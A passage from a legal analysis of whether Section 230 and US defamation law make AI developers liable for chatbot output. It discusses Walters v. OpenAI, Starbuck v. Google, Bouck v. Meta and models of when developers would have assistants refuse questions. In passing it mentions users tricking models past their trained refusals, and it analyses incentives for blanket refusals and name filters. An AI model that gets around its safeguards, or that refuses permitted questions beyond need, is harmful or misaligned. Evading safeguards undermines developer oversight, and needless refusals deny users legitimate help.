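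Rewriting the user's own text works similarly. Suppose a tenant pastes in a letter accusing a landlord of keeping her deposit and asks the assistant to fix the grammar. The accusation is still hers after the edit. But if she asks for something more forceful and the assistant adds that the landlord has cheated other tenants, she didn't provide that claim, and it is hard to see who did except the company running the model.

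The argument that an answer is someone else's information is weakest when the model invents a fact. The user didn't state it and no source contains it, so the only people who could count as "another information content provider" are the millions whose writing the developer used for training.

### Arguments for treating the answer as someone else's

A developer could still argue that a model's answers are other people's information because they statistically recombine what those millions of people wrote. It could point to the statute's list of software functions, which includes digesting, reorganizing and translating content. But the list helps only to show that the developer runs an interactive computer service, and such a service can still be the author of some of what it displays, as Roommates.com was of its questions. Kozinski also rejected a similar argument, writing that immunity for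 every website that uses data "initially obtained from third parties" would destroy the exception for developing content. Human writers also learn from other people's text, and their libels are still considered their own.

Another argument is that the user caused the answer by asking for it. Roommates.com made a similar argument when it pointed out that each subscriber took the last step before a profile appeared. Kozinski replied that a cinema projectionist pushes the last button before a film is shown, but that doesn't make him its sole producer. The argument is stronger when the answer results mostly from the user's efforts, for example when the user tricks a model into writing something its developer trained it to refuse. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, quotes the law professor Jess Miers, who finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets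 around reasonable safeguards. That seems fair, though it sounds more like a reason to find that the developer wasn't negligent than to find that it wrote nothing.

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that a generative tool is neutral because it depends on what the user types and works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. They think it should get the same protection as a tool that merely suggests keywords to an advertiser. They are right that the tool works the same way for any purpose. However, the search engine in *Roommates.com* was also neutral in that it added nothing to what made the search unlawful, while a tool that writes the false sentence does add something, whatever its designers intended.

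Brown also considers whether the chatbot could be the other "information content provider". The definition requires a "person or entity", and Air Canada's attempt to describe its chatbot as a separate legal entity failed. If a court accepted the idea, the victim could sue only a defendant that owns nothing and cannot appear in court. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Brown quotes, objects to immunity for libellous AI output because it would leave the victim with no recourse "against anyone".

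Opponents of protection can also quote Chris Cox, a former congressman who helped write Section 230. He said in 2023 that the law protects a company only if it did not contribute to creating the content, so it would be no defence when ChatGPT's own content is challenged. A legislator's opinion 27 years later doesn't bind any court, but this one agrees with the ordinary meaning of "in part". Miers reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. She considers chatbots tightly controlled systems that express their developers' editorial choices, which makes the developers at least partial creators. She also expects that the law will eventually need a new immunity for text with mixed authorship.

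When a model invents facts, the case against Section 230 protection looks much stronger than the case for it. The two are more evenly matched for faithful summaries and light edits. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor quoted in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), draws a similar line between AI that extracts snippets and sources, which often keeps its immunity, and chatbots that compose something new.

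### What the courts have done so far

The closest rulings come from trial courts, and two of them concern advertisements rather than chatbots. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements on Facebook that used his likeness. A federal judge in Northern California let the case continue, accepting for the time being that Meta might have contributed to the fraud by optimizing how the advertisements looked.

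*Bouck v. Meta*, decided in the same court on March 24, 2026, went further. The claimants had lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock, which they had found through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates promotional text and images from an advertiser's idea. In the judge's example, as Baran and colleagues describe it, a scammer asks for an advertisement promising astronomical weekly returns, and the tool adds a pitch to people tired of living paycheck to paycheck. The judge said that this language "was all Meta" and that the scammers had inspired it but not written it.

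He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he assumed that the allegations were true. No court ever decided whether Meta's tool had in fact written the fraudulent passages. In June the same judge dismissed the case under a 1998 statute that bars certain securities fraud claims from being brought under state law. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to write the advertisements, as the claimants had argued to get past Section 230, then the suit was about Meta's own false statements in connection with a sale of securities. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that two similar suits ended the same way in July.

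Goldman, a law professor, suggests that the March ruling in *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 covers what a model reproduces verbatim from its index or its user, but nothing new that it writes. This reading is stricter than *Roommates.com*, under which new wording should matter only if it contributes to the illegality. *Roommates.com* would protect a faithful summary of a libellous page, but this reading of *Bouck* would not.

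Baran and colleagues think the judge did not need to call the advertisements Meta's creation, because a finding of material contribution would have been enough to defeat the defence. The label could increase Meta's liability. By their account, a company that contributes to someone else's false advertising is liable only if it knew what was happening, whereas the creator of a false advertisement can be liable under federal law without any intent to deceive.

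On the same day, the same judge protected Meta in a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. Scammers had used the claimants' likenesses in fraudulent investment advertisements, and the claimants objected to how Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The judge regarded Meta's distribution tools as neutral because the scammers had made up the false endorsements. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), also in Northern California, the court found that X did not lose its protection by using AI to moderate content, according to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client advisory from the law firm Crowell & Moring. In that court, an AI system that removes or distributes other people's material is much safer from liability than one that writes.

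The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, gives platforms less protection for distributing content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok's "For You" page showed a child a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok didn't make the video, but its algorithm picked it using data about her. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case that treated a platform's selection of content as the platform's own expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the selection is TikTok's expression for First Amendment purposes, it is not information provided by another.

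*Anderson* weakens the case for giving assistants Section 230 protection. An answer that a model composes looks even more like a company's own expression than a ranking of videos does. Even a verbatim quotation might lose protection if the assistant chose that passage for that user, although the defence is stronger when an assistant answers a specific question than when a feed shows a child something she never asked for. The ruling also makes it awkward for a developer to claim in the same case that its model's output is both its own protected speech and someone else's information.

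Crowell & Moring's advice also cites *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) as support for protecting neutral algorithms. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled on whether Twitter had aided and abetted terrorism and did not interpret Section 230.

This suggests a trend, though not yet a rule. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), Blavin and Nguyen see courts becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 at the dismissal stage when claimants allege that an AI tool contributed to unlawful content. Blavin was among the lawyers for the defendants in *California v. Meta*, so he is unlikely to exaggerate the weakness of the defence.

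### The defence in the hands of chatbot makers

Asked at a 2023 Senate hearing whether Section 230 applied to his company's product, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework." Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025) cited this remark after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company in *Raine v. OpenAI*, and said the big question was whether OpenAI would use Section 230 as a defence. The claimants could quote Altman's remark, but it would not prevent OpenAI from raising the defence, because a chief executive's opinion is not a waiver. Defendants' lawyers usually plead every defence that might apply, partly because they may lose any they leave out.

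Accounts conflict on whether the chatbot company Character.AI invoked Section 230 in an earlier suicide case against it. Semafor reported that the company had sought dismissal on both First Amendment and Section 230 grounds, and that the judge did not directly address Section 230. Pete Furlong, who worked on the case against the company, told Nolan that it had not raised Section 230, which he took as a sign that AI companies doubt the defence.

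Women depicted in sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, have brought a proposed class action against the company. A federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In July 2026 xAI itself sued a user over abusive images, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). Suing the user fits the argument that whoever writes the prompt is responsible for the result. But under (f)(3) the user's responsibility does not rule out the company's, and a court could find that both created the image.

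Section 230 also overrides state laws aimed at generative tools, but only if they would hold the company liable for someone else's information. Minnesota has banned sexually explicit AI deepfakes, and on September 4, 2026, a federal judge denied a request from Elon Musk's company to block the ban, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). The denial does not establish that the ban is valid.

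### A defence to liability, not an immunity from suit

Even a developer protected by Section 230 may have to spend a lot of money proving it. *California v. Meta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on August 10, 2026, arose from thousands of suits claiming that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in young people. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some claims but allowed others to continue. Meta appealed immediately, before trial.

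Parties in federal court normally have to wait for a final judgment before they can appeal. A narrow exception covers rulings that an appeals court could not effectively correct later. A denial of immunity from suit, which some government officials have, can qualify because that immunity is meant to prevent a trial. A defence to liability is different, because a company that loses at trial can still win on appeal and owe nothing.

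Meta relied on the words "No cause of action may be brought" in the part of Section 230 that deals with state law. The judges read this as a provision about which state laws survive, and noted that Congress has stated immunity from suit explicitly in other statutes. They admitted that their court had sometimes called Section 230 an "immunity from suit", but said it had done so loosely and without deciding the point. They therefore dismissed the appeal. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief supporting the claimants, points out in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that neither side won on whether Section 230 covers the claims.

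Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), argues that Section 230 is valuable mainly because it ends bad cases early, and quotes Kozinski's "duck-bites" line against the new ruling. Cope, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that services without Meta's resources may take down users' speech to avoid the expense of defending it.

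The ruling is narrower than some of its critics' language suggests, though they are right about the cost. Companies in the Ninth Circuit have lost the right to an immediate appeal when a trial judge rejects their defence, but judges can still dismiss a case at the start. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed a proposed class action over scam apps in Google's app store, although the claimants may amend their complaint. A trial judge can also permit an early appeal, as Meta once unsuccessfully asked the judge in this case to do.

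The ruling raises *D*, the cost of defending a suit, which lowers the refusal threshold. In the same invented example, an immune developer has 5 cents at stake in each answer and expects an unlawful one to cost $1 on average. One answer in two million draws a suit. If judges dismiss these suits quickly, at $10,000 each, the threshold is about 1 in 22. If each suit costs $50,000, it falls to 1 in 40. If a typical suit goes through trial and appeal and costs $100,000, legal fees use up the whole 5 cents, and the developer does best to refuse everything, even though it would hardly ever lose.

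AI developers are especially likely to bear this cost, because material contribution often depends on disputed facts. In *Bouck*, someone would have had to find out which words the scammers typed and which the tool added. The ruling will also slow the development of the law, because an appeals court may not consider whether Section 230 covers a chatbot until a case reaches final judgment, and companies can settle the cases they expect to lose.

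### What the line rewards

Full immunity would leave a developer with only commercial reasons to refuse. The developer could also filter as much as it liked without being treated as a publisher for doing so, as Prodigy was. But it would have no legal reason to filter, as in the earlier comparison, where immunity removed the legal case for both filters.

Drawing the line at material contribution has a stronger effect on design, because it exposes one kind of answer to much more liability than another. Crowell & Moring advise platforms to keep generating separate from hosting, to label what the AI wrote, and to avoid prompts and default settings that steer outputs according to their content. A developer following that advice would build an assistant that behaves more like a search engine, quoting passages and linking to them. Labels would help the developer show which words came from someone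 else, but a claimant could also use them to identify which sentences to sue over.

Quoting a source can be less accurate than writing an original answer. Suppose a user asks an assistant about a company's honesty. The assistant can copy the most relevant accusation from a forum, which is false and defamatory 1 time in 25, or it can compare several pages and write its own conclusion, which is false and defamatory 1 time in 500. If Section 230 protects the quotation, a false one costs the developer $1 on average, or 4 cents per quotation. A false conclusion in the model's own words costs $100 on average, or 20 cents per answer. If an answer is worth 5 cents to the developer, it would have the assistant quote the forum and refuse to write the comparison, and users would read twenty times as many false accusations as they would in the assistant's own conclusions.

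The line may also discourage rewriting that would make an answer safer. Say a web page makes ten accusations against the magazine publisher, and the assistant can find support for only one. It could leave out the other nine and report the supported one cautiously in its own words. The developer should keep its protection for removing accusations under the *Roommates.com* test, because removing them makes the result less unlawful. But if the remaining accusation is also false, a claimant could cite *Bouck* and argue that the cautious new sentence is the developer's creation. If the assistant had copied all ten, the page's author would be responsible for all of them. A careful developer might have the assistant quote the supported accusation exactly, which avoids most of the problem but loses the cautious wording.

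Makers of writing tools have an incentive to have the user supply the facts. A tool that corrects grammar and rearranges paragraphs is close to the kind of editor Section 230 protects, but one that adds selling points or new accusations is not. Letting the user choose among several drafts may not help much. As Baran and colleagues read *Bouck*, any version containing text that the algorithm chose by itself can count as the company's creation, even if the advertiser picked that version from a list.

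Meta also argued in *Bouck* that it couldn't have known about the fraud because software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. The judge found this argument "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software for the job. Goldman complains that the judge passed too quickly over the hard question of when a machine can be said to know something. If other courts follow the judge, they could treat the fact that a developer's filter examined a bad answer and passed it as evidence that the developer knew about it. This would bring back some of the reluctance to screen that Congress meant to remove.

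### Bills to exclude AI

Congress could settle the matter by amending the statute. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have denied companies the defence for content their generative systems produce. Nolan reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill with an objection, and that Hawley has since argued for repealing Section 230 altogether.

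Brown opposes a blanket exclusion, though she accepts that Section 230 may not protect generative AI companies in most cases. She would leave the question to courts because responsibility can depend on the kind of application, what the user typed and which safeguards the developer built. She also fears that smaller companies would decide the legal risk was too great. Her objection is most convincing for light editing. An exclusion covering everything a generative model produces or edits could make a developer liable for the tenant's accusation against her landlord just because its model had corrected her punctuation, and (f)(3) already removes protection from facts the model makes up.

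Without Section 230, a developer could still invoke the First Amendment, which might defeat some claims. However, the First Amendment likely gives services that publish other people's content narrower protection than the statute does, according to *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service (Brannon and Holmes, 2024). Without the statute, a developer would have to defend the answer about the magazine publisher under ordinary defamation law.

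## Defamation law when the developer is treated as publisher

Suppose the magazine publisher sues in an American court, and the judge decides that Section 230 does not apply because the accusation came only from the developer's model. The magazine publisher still has to prove defamation. States word the elements differently, but a claimant generally has to show a false statement of fact, publication to someone else, fault and damage. Courts developed these elements for statements that people wrote, and each one raises a difficulty when software wrote the statement.

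Few judges have faced those difficulties. Reason's *Large Libel Models* page collects posts by Eugene Volokh, the law professor who objected to immunity for libellous AI output. By mid-2026 he had counted nine American lawsuits over such output.

### Statements of fact and disclaimers

Parody is usually safe from libel claims because readers don't take it as fact. AEI, a think tank, gives the example of the preacher Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim over a crude magazine parody because the jury thought no reasonable reader would believe it. AI developers argue that their warnings to users that answers may be wrong have much the same effect.

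The argument worked in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which may have been the first American libel suit over a chatbot. Mark Walters hosts radio shows that promote gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrongly stated that the suit accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and was suspicious. He knew within an hour and a half of further research that the accusation was false, according to *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a summary of the case by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

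In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasoning. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings, and was using a version whose information ended before the lawsuit it was summarizing began. She also held that the accusation had no defamatory meaning because Riehl hadn't believed it.

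Before this ruling, Volokh had argued that disclaimers should not protect a developer. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* post on disclaimers, he points out that a newspaper can't escape liability for calling someone a child molester by adding that the report might be inaccurate. People who repeat a rumour can be liable even if they say they don't believe it. A user who accepts a chatbot's terms also can't waive the rights of another person whom its output defames. Volokh would accept a disclaimer that described the output as fiction, but no developer wants to sell its assistant as a source of fiction.

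Volokh is more persuasive on general warnings, but the result in *Walters* also rests on Riehl's specific reasons to doubt the answer he received. Someone checking up on a magazine publisher, by contrast, may have had a hundred correct answers from the same assistant and stopped noticing the warning. Volokh quotes a related point that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users come to trust the models.

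Google has had less success with the argument so far. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, sued over AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays with its search results, alleging that one described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google replied that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking the summaries as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the judge let part of the case proceed in September, finding that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all.

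Developers will display warnings whatever courts decide, because a warning costs almost nothing and might win a case. AEI sees *Walters* as encouraging companies to be open about their products' faults. But users can't tell from a warning on every answer which sentence to doubt. A note that the assistant had found no source for the word "scam" would help them much more, and would give the developer a better defence under Cason's approach, which depends on what the particular reader knew.

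### Publication to someone else

In defamation law, a statement counts as published once it reaches at least one person other than the claimant. Courts presume that a newspaper has readers, but a chatbot's answer normally appears on one user's screen. Most people will discover a false answer about themselves only by asking the chatbot, and an answer that only the claimant has seen does not count as published.

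In late 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed cancelled contracts. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*.

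The fullest judicial discussion of publication by a chatbot came in a case brought by Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained in a post on X that tagged Google and some of its executives, and a Google employee began corresponding with him. In February 2024 she told him she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck wrote to Google again in July and August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. His lawsuit lists 22 later statements by Google's AI tools, dated August 14 to October 17, 2025, including false claims that women had accused him of rape, that he had a criminal record, and that he had shot a man in the leg.

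Google said publicly that the suit mostly concerned Bard hallucinations it had dealt with in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. If Starbuck's dates are right, that doesn't account for the 22 statements. In court, Google said that he had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled, as Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*.

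In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) of the Delaware Superior Court refused on July 24 to dismiss the case. On publication, she relied partly on two unnamed people who had asked Starbuck about things Google's AI had told them, and on a chatbot response saying it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was treating the chatbot as reliable on this point but unreliable on everything else. Adams answered that she had to accept any allegation that could possibly be true, and that nobody had yet shown what information about its users the system could access.

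The figure is probably another hallucination, since a chatbot doesn't usually have access to other people's conversations. But Google can search its own records, and Starbuck may now ask for them. Publication is therefore easier to allege than to prove, and surviving a motion to dismiss is valuable to a claimant because it allows them to request such records.

Adams also refused to follow *Walters* on the relevance of the recipient's belief. The test in Delaware is whether a recipient would understand that the statement was defamatory, not whether the recipient believed it. Riehl's scepticism might therefore have mattered less there.

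### Negligence and actual malice

How much fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. Volokh told Lawfare that negligence may be enough for private figures who can prove a loss, while public figures must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court introduced this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect criticism of officials, and later extended it to other public figures. A claimant must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require.

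To decide whether OpenAI was negligent, Cason compared it with a reasonable publisher in its position. Walters offered no evidence of what procedures such a publisher would have used. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make false statements. Cason rejected this as strict liability, because it would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters would have lost even if OpenAI had been negligent, because he was a public figure and the evidence showed no actual malice. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters did not rebut this testimony.

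In his post, Goldman questions whether industry practice is a good measure of care, because OpenAI is large enough to set that practice and smaller developers may not be able to match it. The case was also a weak test of the standard because Walters offered so little evidence. A better-prepared claimant could name a precaution OpenAI had left out and estimate its cost, as the Hand formula requires.

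Volokh similarly thinks a private claimant could borrow the reasoning of design-defect cases and argue that the developer built the system carelessly, without showing that anyone had warned the company about the particular falsehood. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* develops the analogy. The magazine publisher could argue that a careful developer would compare each accusation with the pages cited for it.

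The difference in fault standards gives a developer reason to treat famous and obscure people differently. If a false answer about a senator had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a successful claim, and one about a local firm had a 1 in 1,000 chance, then with the other figures from the earlier example, the assistant would refuse questions about the senator only when the risk of libel exceeded 1 in 20, but would refuse questions about the firm when it exceeded 1 in 2,000. The model is also likely to make more mistakes about the firm, because people have written less about it. As a result, users would get the least help with those they most often need to check, such as local builders and landlords.

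### Whose state of mind counts

Actual malice depends on what someone knew or suspected, and nobody at the developer had read the allegedly defamatory sentence before the user did. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* argues that algorithms can't form the necessary intent, so courts may ask whether the company designed its model recklessly or failed to correct it after receiving notice.

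Delaware law requires a claimant to prove that the people in the organisation responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper, those people might be a reporter and an editor. Google argued that letters to its legal department did not show what its engineers knew. Adams was not convinced that the department had no responsibility for policing the AI's output, particularly since running such a system is a team effort. She left the question for later, when Starbuck will have to show who read his letters and what they did.

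The requirement could reward poor internal communication. If only the engineers' knowledge counts, a company is safer when customer service doesn't pass complaints on to them. A court could respond by treating whoever handles complaints as responsible for the publication, and Adams's remarks don't rule that out.

Starbuck also argues that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI, citing the chatbot's own output as evidence. Adams declined to rule out that the system could examine its own design and report on it accurately. Claims Journal (2026) noted that she identified this and other novel issues without resolving them. At trial, the chatbot's statement should carry little weight unless engineering records support it, because a model can fabricate an admission of bias just as it can fabricate a criminal conviction.

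### Volokh's notice proposal

Volokh agrees that a developer is very unlikely to know, when it designs a model, that the model will defame a particular person. But he writes in the published article, *Large Libel Models*, that the developer can find out afterwards, and he tentatively argues that a developer might show actual malice if it receives notice of a specific falsehood and refuses to act.

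*Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the example of a man, R.R., who complains that a chatbot has invented a federal prosecution of him and supported it with made-up newspaper quotations. Someone at the company can search for the quotations and find that they don't exist. The company can then add the accusation to a list of statements that its output filter blocks. If the company ignores R.R. and the assistant repeats the accusation, the company now knows that the accusation is false.

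In *Zeran*, Chief Judge Wilkinson refused to make AOL liable for defamatory posts after it was notified of them, because Section 230 protected it. Volokh sees no reason to treat a developer without that protection better than a bookseller, who becomes liable after learning that a book contains a libel. He also compares the developer to a reporter who calls the subject of a story and hears him deny it. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), a newspaper failed to listen to tapes that might have cleared the man it accused, and the Supreme Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice.

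The filter may miss the accusation when the model rewords it, and it may block answers about R.R. that are harmless. Volokh accepts this but says a developer needs to take only reasonable steps. Most people who damage R.R.'s reputation will simply have asked about him, without trying to get around a filter. Volokh would put the burden on the company to prove that nothing better was feasible.

A bigger problem, which Wu raised about hosts, is that a company could suppress true criticism by complaining about it. Volokh's answer is to limit the duty. He is inclined not to make developers investigate when a credible source really did make the accusation and its subject disputes it. The duty would still cover invented quotations, imaginary lawsuits and similar errors that someone can check quickly. The limit is sensible, but it works only if developers trust courts to apply it, because a developer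 that expects a trial over every complaint it rejects will reject very few.

Volokh also acknowledges, in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, that juries may sympathise with an injured person and find even the best possible design unreasonable, which could lead companies to drop useful features. In *The First Stab Theory*, on the same blog, he says that perhaps the strongest argument for immunity is that an AI answer can be a valuable first attempt at research, which the user then checks. That argument fits Riehl well, but not Wolf River's customers if they cancelled contracts because of what they had read.

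Other writers accept the basic idea but disagree about how far it goes. John Goldberg, a tort scholar at Harvard, finds most of Volokh's analysis persuasive but considers the prospects for liability "in some ways less grim", according to Volokh's post *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*. In his review of the article for Jotwell, Goldberg stressed that private figures might win without having given notice. The James Madison Institute's *AI free speech and fitting LLMs into existing law* proposes a narrower rule. The complaint would have to identify the exact prompt and output, the claimant would have to prove concrete harm, and the developer would not be liable if the user had requested or suggested the accusation. The last condition would be a problem for the magazine publisher, since its accuser's question contained the word "scam".

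Keene's case could become a good test of notice. He says he complained to Google in May 2025 and again after late June, and that Google privately apologised for an error by its AI. His amended complaint alleges that new false statements appeared as late as September 2026. The earlier statements called him a murderer, but one from September called him a former drug-dealing "kingpin". If notice covers only the specific falsehood, Google may have had no notice of the later one.

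### Damage

Most states let a libel claimant win without proving a financial loss, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications* explains. But when a statement concerns a public matter, constitutional law requires a claimant who cannot show actual malice to prove actual harm, which is difficult if only a few unknown users saw the AI's answer.

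Walters admitted under oath that he had suffered no actual damages. The ABA Journal reported that Cason held he could not recover punitive damages because he had not requested a correction or retraction.

Starbuck avoided this difficulty at the first stage. Google argued that Tennessee law applied, since he lives there, and that it does not allow courts to presume damages. Adams found that she didn't need to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck had described his fear that someone who believed the accusations would attack him or his family, and he had also received death threats.

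Wolf River has better evidence of loss than either man. Its complaint describes a customer who gave up a $150,000 contract in March 2025 after reading that the company was facing a lawsuit. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh writes that the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River seems to be a private figure with measurable losses.

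### How little the surviving suits have decided

The most recent reported ruling in Wolf River's case concerns which court should hear it. Google had 30 days to move the case to federal court after learning that more than $75,000 was at stake. Wolf River's letter of March 14, 2025, had mentioned $24.7 million, but Google waited until June 9. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. He did not consider whether the summary was defamatory or whether Google was at fault.

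Adams's ruling addresses the law more fully but decides none of the facts. On a motion to dismiss, a Delaware judge asks whether a claimant could conceivably win if the allegations were true. Google had also agreed to assume, for that motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory. Keene's suit is in federal court, where a claim must be plausible, not merely conceivable, so its survival is slightly better evidence that such claims can succeed.

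*Walters* shows that surviving an early motion to dismiss may mean little. OpenAI also moved to dismiss that case at the start. The Gwinnett County Superior Court denied the motion without giving reasons in its January 2024 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*, but OpenAI won the case 16 months later.

Still, a developer has to pay for those months of litigation, which may persuade it to settle. Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 over statements by its AI assistant. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. According to techyes' *Anti diversity activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google now*, the full terms are unknown, and no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot by late 2025. The settlement sets no precedent, but other claimants will have noticed it. The Munich court went further than any of these American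 rulings by holding Google liable, though Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

### Removing one false statement

A developer that loses a libel case can't delete the accusation the way a newspaper can delete an article from its website, because the model contains no stored copy of it. The model's weights make certain words likely in certain contexts, and they also help produce answers about other magazines, other complaints and other firms with similar names. The model may also create the accusation only when it combines several web pages, as in the scam example.

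The developer can train the model further on correct answers about the publisher. This makes the false answer less likely but doesn't rule it out, particularly if a user asks in another language or requests a list of dishonest publishers. The training could also lead the model to deny the true complaint about the similarly named firm. Volokh's filter would avoid these problems because it works on the output and doesn't change the model.

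| Measure | Cost | What it misses | What else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name filter | Very low | Descriptions that leave out the name | All lawful answers about that person or firm, and about anyone who shares the name |
| Filter for one accusation | Low, though someone must check each complaint | Some rewordings | Some true answers, such as a report that the accusation is false |
| Retraining | High, and slow | Questions unlike the training examples | Possibly answers about similar people or firms |
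| Source checking | A small amount for every answer | Falsehoods that appear in a source | True statements that the search did not find |

Source checking, or grounding, is the only one of these that can prevent a falsehood before anyone complains. It seems well suited to the cases so far. Wolf River says none of the pages Google cited mentioned a lawsuit by the attorney general. Keene says Google cited a Wikipedia article for a life sentence it did not mention. Starbuck alleges the cited sources were made up. If the claimants are right, a program that opened each cited page and looked for the accusation could have caught all of these errors.

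Grounding an answer in a source doesn't make it true. Someone who repeats a libel can be liable for it even if they name the source, unless Section 230 or another defence applies. Relying on a credible source mainly helps the developer show that it wasn't negligent or reckless. Two of the newer suits on Volokh's list allege that an AI mischaracterised something rather than made everything up, and a simple search for matching words would be less likely to catch a mischaracterisation.

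The choice between the two filters depends on how courts treat the false answers that a filter misses. Suppose users ask 10,000 questions a year that mention the magazine publisher, and 20 of the answers would repeat the accusation. A name filter blocks all 10,000 answers, which costs the developer $500 in lost business at 5 cents each. A filter for the accusation blocks 18 of the 20 false answers and 30 lawful ones by mistake, which costs $2.40, but it lets two false answers through.

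In the earlier example, each false answer after a complaint had a 1 in 10 chance of costing the developer $100,000. The narrower filter's two misses would cost $20,000 on average, so the developer would choose the name filter. But Volokh says that reasonable steps should be enough to avoid liability for knowing defamation. If courts agreed, and the chance of a successful claim fell to the 1 in 5,000 assumed for a careful developer, the two misses would cost $40 on average. The narrower filter would be much cheaper, and users could still ask about the publisher's prices.

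### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation.

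OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It restored the name within days, but the other names on the list still stopped the chatbot. OpenAI did not say that libel complaints had led to those blocks, though the names make this a reasonable guess.

As expected from the table, blocking a name also affected everyone who shared it, and a person could stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page by putting a blocked name on it. Developers have since made web search a routine part of their assistants, which makes it easier to check an answer about a person before showing it.

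### Can looking for errors make a developer liable?

Some lawyers might advise a developer not to look too closely at its mistakes, because knowledge turns an error into actual malice. CompuServe benefited from such ignorance. The advice has some basis in law, because the Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that failing to investigate is not by itself reckless.

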